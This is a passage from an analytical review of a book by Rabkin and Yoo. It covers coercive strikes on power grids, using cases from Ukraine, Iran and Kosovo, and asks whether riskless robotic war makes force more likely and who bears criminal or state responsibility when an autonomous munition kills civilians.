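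Rabkin and Yoo could reply that commanders already make forecasts under the existing test, and that lawyers accept reasonable ones. This is true, but an army can usually find out whether losing a bridge slowed the enemy's tanks. It is much harder to tell whether a blackout made a president more willing to negotiate, and governments at war have strong incentives to believe that one more attack will bring the enemy to the table.

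*Striking Power* argues that precise weapons can limit civilian harm. Drones could disable a few critical components of a power network and leave the rest intact, so that engineers could restore power after a settlement. Vitkowsky doubts that this would keep the harm small, because even a short blackout puts hospital patients at risk, turns off traffic lights and slows ambulances. He also notes that a precise strike on a transformer can still have imprecise political effects. In a second, more favourable review, the Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, he adds that the human costs "often will defy accurate prediction".

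A deeper difficulty is that the same disruption largely causes both the harm to civilians and the pressure on their government. A blackout of a few hours kills few people, but few leaders would surrender over one. In May 1999, NATO dropped graphite filaments that short-circuited much of Serbia's grid without destroying it. Engineers soon restored most of the power, and NATO attacked the grid again later that month with ordinary bombs. A blackout long enough to frighten a government would also spoil medicines and stop water treatment. Losing some other targets, such as a state bank or a leader's private businesses, may hurt the regime much more than the public. The proposal would be easier to defend if Rabkin and Yoo limited it to such targets.

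### Strikes on power grids since 2022

In 2024, the International Criminal Court applied the existing law to attacks on a power grid when it issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian commanders and the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in the winter of 2022–23. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the campaign had hit civilian objects. Where a plant might have been a military objective, they thought the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. The warrants are not convictions, but in issuing them the judges relied on both of the rules Rabkin and Yoo want to loosen.

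Under the new test, Russia would have a better defence. It could argue that a few cold weeks would persuade Kyiv to settle and end a war that was killing hundreds of people a day. Rabkin and Yoo can't reply that Russia started the war, because the laws of war bind both sides equally. They would have to show that Russia's forecast was unreasonable, or that the later deaths were too many. Ukraine was still fighting in 2026, but a court would have to judge the forecast by what Russia could have known in 2022.

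The United States has come close to using the book's approach openly. In March 2026, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. In July, he threatened to hit power plants and bridges unless Iran returned to negotiations, according to Egypt Independent's *Trump renews threat to hit Iran's power plants and bridges* (2026). Both threats were coercion in the book's sense. But Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* recounts that Trump's UN ambassador, Mike Waltz, defended such strikes under the old rule, arguing that the infrastructure also served the military.

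The dual-use argument is serious because armies often draw power from the civilian grid. Dunlap thinks Iran's military does. The Pentagon also treats "war-sustaining" industry as a military objective, though many other states reject this view. But the argument has to hold for each plant individually. According to CERL's *US commanders would be in 'untenable position'*, Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer, thinks an order to hit all of Iran's bridges and power plants would be illegal. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, likewise holds that infrastructure must meet both parts of the test for a military objective.

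Dunlap's other argument is reprisal, which means breaking a rule to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The United States has never accepted that the ban on reprisals against civilians binds states outside Additional Protocol I, which neither it nor Iran has joined. Reprisal might justify some of the strikes that Rabkin and Yoo want, but a lawful reprisal has to stop once the enemy complies, so it can't be used to extract a peace deal.

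Iran is also a partial test of whether the pressure works. By July, strikes had knocked out about 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity and damaged more than 2,000 points on the network, according to the head of the state grid company, quoted by Alhurra. The lost capacity was only about 4% of what Iran reported before the war, and the country had rolling blackouts long before the strikes. Iran had still not given way over the strait. A full campaign against the grid might have done more, and would surely have killed more people. Schmitt (2026) judges in *Strategic Attack on Iran* that airpower there was "both essential and insufficient".

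Iran was doing the same to its neighbours. In July, it hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait, where about 90% of drinking water comes from desalination, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Rabkin and Yoo could say that a lawless enemy will do this whatever the rules are, and that the threat of an equal response may deter it. But it didn't deter Iran in this case, when the United States was already striking Iranian infrastructure. Gulf states with a few large water plants also have more to lose from such an exchange than most countries do.

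Yoo has not applied the book's test to Iran. *Another Reason for Regime Change* (Yoo 2026) calls threats against Iran's grid lawful because the grid is dual-use, and cites Kosovo. In 2017, he and Rabkin wrote that military lawyers had "turned somersaults" to defend the Kosovo strikes on that ground. The 2026 article also condemns Iran for hitting utilities, ports and a desalination plant in neighbouring states, and calls its closure of the strait "economic blackmail". Part of this complaint holds under any test, because those states were neutral and Iran also fired cluster munitions into residential areas. But under the book's test, Iran could defend a strike on an enemy's water plant by arguing that it would kill few people and bring a settlement sooner. Yoo doesn't consider that defence, and appeals instead to the rule that militaries may strike only military targets.

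## Risk to one's own forces and responsibility for a machine's choice

When a robot replaces a soldier, an army stops risking that soldier's life. If the robot is autonomous, no one on the spot decides whether to fire. Critics fear that leaders will go to war more readily if none of their own troops can die, and that nobody will answer for it when a machine kills the wrong people. Rabkin and Yoo welcome the lower risk and think the law can still hold someone responsible.

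### Whether safer wars are easier to start

Many people share Philip Alston's complaint that drones let states kill without risking their own forces. P. W. Singer, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, expected that as unmanned systems spread, "we'll become more likely to use force". Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argued that these weapons make it politically easier to go to war. Christof Heyns, who followed Alston as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, worried about "low-intensity but drawn-out applications of force" that never quite end and leave no time for recovery.

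Rabkin and Yoo reply that this objection confuses *jus ad bellum* with *jus in bello*. Whether the United States may fight al-Qaeda at all doesn't depend on whether it uses a drone, a missile or a team of commandos. They are right about the law, but the critics are mostly predicting how leaders will behave, and the legal distinction doesn't refute that prediction.

Their comparison with older long-range weapons is stronger, because states never treated artillery or missiles as unlawful just because they kept their crews safe. They write, "Superiority, however, does not equal illegality." Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly argues that a critic who wants war to stay dangerous for the attacker would have to ban high-altitude bombing and even sniper rifles. A ban on autonomous weapons would also force a country like Ukraine to send people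 where it could have sent machines. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Heller cites, compare this to holding soldiers and civilians hostage to make politicians behave.

Heller still considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and thinks critics have understated it. Voters dislike the deaths of foreign civilians as well as those of their own soldiers. In survey experiments in two Western countries, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. A robot that killed fewer civilians would therefore remove a second reason for restraint. This is awkward for Rabkin and Yoo, because democracies may be willing to fight more often as robots get better at obeying the laws of war.

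The drone campaign in Pakistan is some evidence for the critics. By the book's figures, the United States launched 11 strikes there from 2004 to 2007 and 117 in 2010 alone. It would hardly have sent troops or crewed bombers into a partner country 117 times in a year. But the number fell to 24 in 2014, so having cheap and safe weapons does not always increase the use of force. Robots may also add less to the temptation to use force than critics think, because crewed aircraft are already very safe for a strong air force. In 2017, Rabkin and Yoo imagined Israel and the United States using drones against Iran's nuclear sites because the risk to pilots had deterred the two countries from attacking. In June 2025, both countries attacked those sites with crewed aircraft and lost no pilots.

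Heather Roff, a political philosopher, goes further than the other critics. According to Phillips (2021) in *The Automation of Authority*, she argues that even a state defending itself can't justify a war it plans to fight with autonomous weapons, because they would embitter the enemy, make a settlement harder and set off an arms race. Phillips answers that any lopsided war breeds resentment, and that the stable democracies most likely to build these weapons will supervise them closely. He is probably right about resentment, but his point about democracies is weaker now that Russia is among the states using such weapons.

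### Frequency and total harm

Rabkin and Yoo largely accept that force may become more common. They write that robots may "spread war farther in reach, but shallower in destructiveness". They also judge weapons by total harm, so their argument holds only if the fall in harm per operation more than offsets the rise in the number of operations.

In a hypothetical example, a country carries out 10 operations in a decade with crewed forces, and each kills 100 people, for a total of 1,000 deaths. Robots then cut the deaths per operation by 60%, to 40, but the country carries out 30 operations instead of 10, so total deaths rise by 20%, to 1,200. With a 60% cut, total deaths fall only if the number of operations is less than 2.5 times what it was before.

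This leaves out any lives that the extra operations save. If one of them stopped a massacre of 1,000 people, using robots would save many lives on balance. Rabkin and Yoo's example is Rwanda, where Hutu extremists killed more than half a million people in 1994, most of them Tutsi, while outside powers mostly stood by. They suggest that drones could have put pressure on the Hutu government's troops. Fear of casualties did contribute to the inaction, because 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia six months earlier. But militias and neighbours did much of the killing with machetes, and drones could not easily have stopped them. The Pentagon also turned down a proposal to jam the radio station that was urging the killers on, partly because the aircraft would have cost about $8,500 an hour. Jamming would have put few Americans at risk, so fear of casualties can't be the whole explanation.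 The rest was mostly indifference, which safer weapons would do little to change.

Lower risk also makes bad wars cheaper, and Rabkin and Yoo give little reason to expect that leaders would mostly choose good ones.

### Flying lower over Kosovo

Removing the crew can also protect civilians. In 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet over Kosovo for much of the war, out of reach of most Serbian air defences. No NATO airman died in combat, but pilots at that height had trouble seeing what they were attacking. On April 14, they bombed vehicles near Djakovica that turned out to be carrying refugees, and killed about 70 people. Rabkin and Yoo argue that NATO could have flown drones lower to confirm that targets were military, putting aircraft at risk instead of civilians.

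This is probably the book's best argument about risk, because it shows that safety for one side need not mean more danger for bystanders. Later practice supports part of it. In March and April 2025, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven American Reapers, together worth about $200 million, and no American died. But a commander doesn't have to use the extra safety to protect civilians. He can keep an expensive drone high to protect it, or send a cheap one low with a poor camera. The duty to do everything feasible to check a target limits this a little, because flying low is much more feasible when there is no crew to lose.

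### Whether soldiers have to share the risk

Some people object to riskless war even if it doesn't make war more common. Paul Kahn, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong because each side threatens the other. If one side runs no risk, it loses that justification, and its attacks begin to look like policing. But police may use force only against people who are guilty or dangerous, and a conscript may be innocent and pose no danger to a drone crew on another continent.

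The philosopher Bradley Strawser took nearly the opposite view in *Moral Predators* (2010), which the book cites in support of drones. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk without good reason. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person, a commander should send the robot. For the same reason, an army fighting justly should use drones wherever they work as well as crewed aircraft.

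Applied to individual attacks, Kahn's argument would also rule out some long-range artillery fire, since a conscript under fire from guns twenty miles away may not threaten the gunners. Yet he may still threaten other people on their side. Kahn's argument is stronger for whole campaigns in which one side can't hurt the other, such as drone strikes far from any battlefield. Strawser's principle doesn't settle those cases, because it assumes that the attack is already justified. It also doesn't favour a drone that spares the pilot but hits more civilians, since that drone doesn't do the job as well.

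### The munition and the bus

Rabkin and Yoo respond in a single paragraph to the objection, made by Asaro and others, that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. They say critics "mistake distance for independence", because somebody still has to order the weapon's deployment. They argue that commanders could be held responsible for its foreseeable decisions, as they already are for some crimes by their troops, and that liability might extend to programmers and designers.

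To test this, suppose a commander launches a munition that circles over ten square miles and destroys any military lorry it finds. The enemy jams the munition's radio link. The software mistakes a bus for a lorry, and 20 civilians die.

Command responsibility, the book's model, doesn't fit this case. It makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime that he knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The munition has committed no crime, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a munition lacks. Heller reports that nearly all scholars on both sides accept this. Schmitt has pointed out that a commander remains liable for the crimes of the people who program and operate the weapon. But if none of them committed a crime, the commander isn't liable under command responsibility.

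That leaves direct liability, which depends on what each person knew.

- If the commander wanted to hit buses, or knew that the munition was virtually certain to hit one, he is guilty, as he would be with any weapon.
- If he had read a test report saying that the software confused buses with lorries, and launched the munition over a busy road anyway, he was reckless. Customary law sometimes treats that as enough, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.
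- If the programmer knew of the fault and the commander didn't, the commander is innocent. In a similar example, Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But that normally means helping someone else commit a crime, and here nobody else did.
- If the software had passed every reasonable test and nobody suspected the fault, nobody is guilty.

Critics call the last outcome an accountability gap. Heller accepts that it will happen, but replies that human soldiers produce the same gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, even through gross negligence, commits no war crime. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Heller concludes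 that what matters is whether machines make such mistakes more often than people do.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines create a wholly new gap, but the two cases are less alike than Heller suggests. A court could convict a commander whose platoon deliberately shot the bus passengers because he should have known what his men were about to do, but "should have known" isn't enough to convict him if he carelessly launches a machine that kills the same passengers. Lawmakers could fix this by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Rabkin and Yoo may have something like this in mind when they say commanders could bear "an even closer responsibility" for machines, but it would be a new rule.

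It would also fit poorly with chapter 4, where they complain that fear of legal liability has made European forces too cautious and will prolong civil wars. They also harshly criticize the International Criminal Court, so enforcement would mostly fall to the army that launched the weapon.

### Foreseeability and evidence

The book limits liability to "foreseeable decisions", a limit that is harder to apply to software that learns, because a munition that keeps learning in the field may behave in ways never seen in testing. Armies can avoid the worst of this unpredictability by freezing the software before launch and retesting it after every change. But even frozen software will end up in situations that nobody tested, and the longer a munition flies without a communications link, the less its commander knows about what is below it.

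An error that is unforeseeable on any one flight can also be almost certain to occur over many flights. If the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a lorry once in 1,000 flights, and an army launches 5,000 munitions, the chance of at least one such mistake is over 99%, though no commander knows which vehicle it will be. It is unclear whether a court would find that the commander knew civilians would die or would treat the deaths as part of the weapon's ordinary accident rate.

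Heller expects responsibility to become easier to establish after the first accident, because a commander who keeps using a weapon that has gone wrong can't plead ignorance. He also expects criminal orders and programming to leave traces in the machine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is more doubtful about jammed drones behind enemy lines, because nobody can check what they detected, even after the strike. He cites the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, whose operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That example is weaker than he suggests, because the operators sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and a court could judge that choice without knowing what the software detected. His concern applies much better to the bus, because the explosion may destroy the munition's records and the commander may learn only that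 it never came back.

Another worry is that so many people build, approve and launch these weapons that each can blame the others. Heller thinks having so many people involved may help prosecutors, since it raises the chance that at least one of them knew about a problem. He adds that the Yugoslavia tribunal, in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, held that prosecutors don't have to name the individual culprit to convict a commander, but must show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control. The ruling still requires a guilty individual, so it doesn't help if a tester knew half of the problem and an officer knew the other half.

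### Judging the system and paying the victims

Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks lawyers should judge the whole system of people, machines and rules, from early research to the review after a strike, and not just the final decision to fire (Legal Theory Blog, *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026). His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was using an interface with known design flaws that nobody had corrected, so Regan blames neither simple human error nor a malfunction.

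In the bus case, Regan's approach would mean asking whether testers had ever shown the software a bus, and whether anyone had told the commander the results. This is a sensible way to prevent the next accident, but it spreads responsibility so widely that there may be nobody to punish. The Navy court-martialled no one over the Vincennes, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his time in command.

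In 1996, however, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. State responsibility is separate from individual criminal liability. Under a 1907 Hague convention and Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the laws of war must pay compensation, and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. Nobody has to prove that a particular person had a guilty mind, and the state can't blame the machine, because its own forces launched it.

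But the state owes compensation only for violations, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as one. Victims also rarely have a court in which they can sue a foreign army. States could solve the problem of mistakes by agreeing to pay regardless of fault, as they did for satellites in a 1972 convention that makes the launching state liable for any damage on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over the Canadian north in 1978. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants enforceable duties on states, as well as liability for the companies that build the weapons, which he says the draft before the Geneva conference left out. Rabkin and Yoo's argument is compatible with a duty to pay, which would give armies a strong reason to test their software on civilian vehicles such as buses.

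### Whether a human has to decide

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the law always found someone to punish or to hold liable for damages, because they believe that only a human may decide to kill. Heyns argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" can't do justice to such a decision, even if it is more accurate than a person, and that a human should "decide afresh" each time.

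Heller answers that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything. It applies rules that people have written, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. This fairly describes the munition and the lorries. But Heyns wanted a person to consider each target, and nobody considered any particular lorry or its driver. His demand would also rule out a lot of ordinary warfare, because gunners who shell a wood at night don't consider each soldier in it.

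Rabkin and Yoo say that leading moral works on war, by John Rawls and Michael Walzer, contain no principle requiring a human to pull every trigger. This is weak evidence, because neither was writing mainly about machines that could pull the trigger themselves. Their main argument is better. They ask what we would want if we were the targets, and suggest that we should care more about whether the killing has legitimate grounds than about whether a human makes the final decision. A villager would probably choose a robot that shoots the wrong person three times in a thousand over soldiers who do so six times in a thousand.

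Legitimate grounds may involve more than a correct result, though. Strawser, who defended piloted drones, argued in a 2015 article with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons. Many people would object to a computer that sentenced defendants to death, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, because a defendant is owed a hearing by someone who can understand him. A soldier in a tank gets no hearing, so the demand for a human decision seems weak there. It is stronger for strikes on named individuals, which Phillips, citing Glenn Voelz, compares to arrest warrants. The man whom analysts follow for weeks in the book's Reaper example is such a case. The decision to strike him depends on evidence about what he has done, and it is reasonable to insist that a person weigh that evidence.

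A person can also refuse to fire. Heller discusses a German soldier spared by Allied troops at Anzio, in Italy, who could lawfully have killed him. Heller replies that the soldier may later have murdered prisoners. That is possible, but the soldier may also have gone home. Heller suspects that some critics want less killing of every kind, even lawful killing, and fear that machines would be too good at war. That wish is coherent, but it doesn't count under the test of legitimate grounds.

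The demand for a human decision is hardest to dismiss when a machine's choice could start a war. Phillips considers weapons that a state deploys in peacetime and that can attack without anyone's approval. In just war theory, only a proper authority, usually a government, may take a country to war. An order to deploy the weapons does little to meet this requirement if it came months before the crisis.
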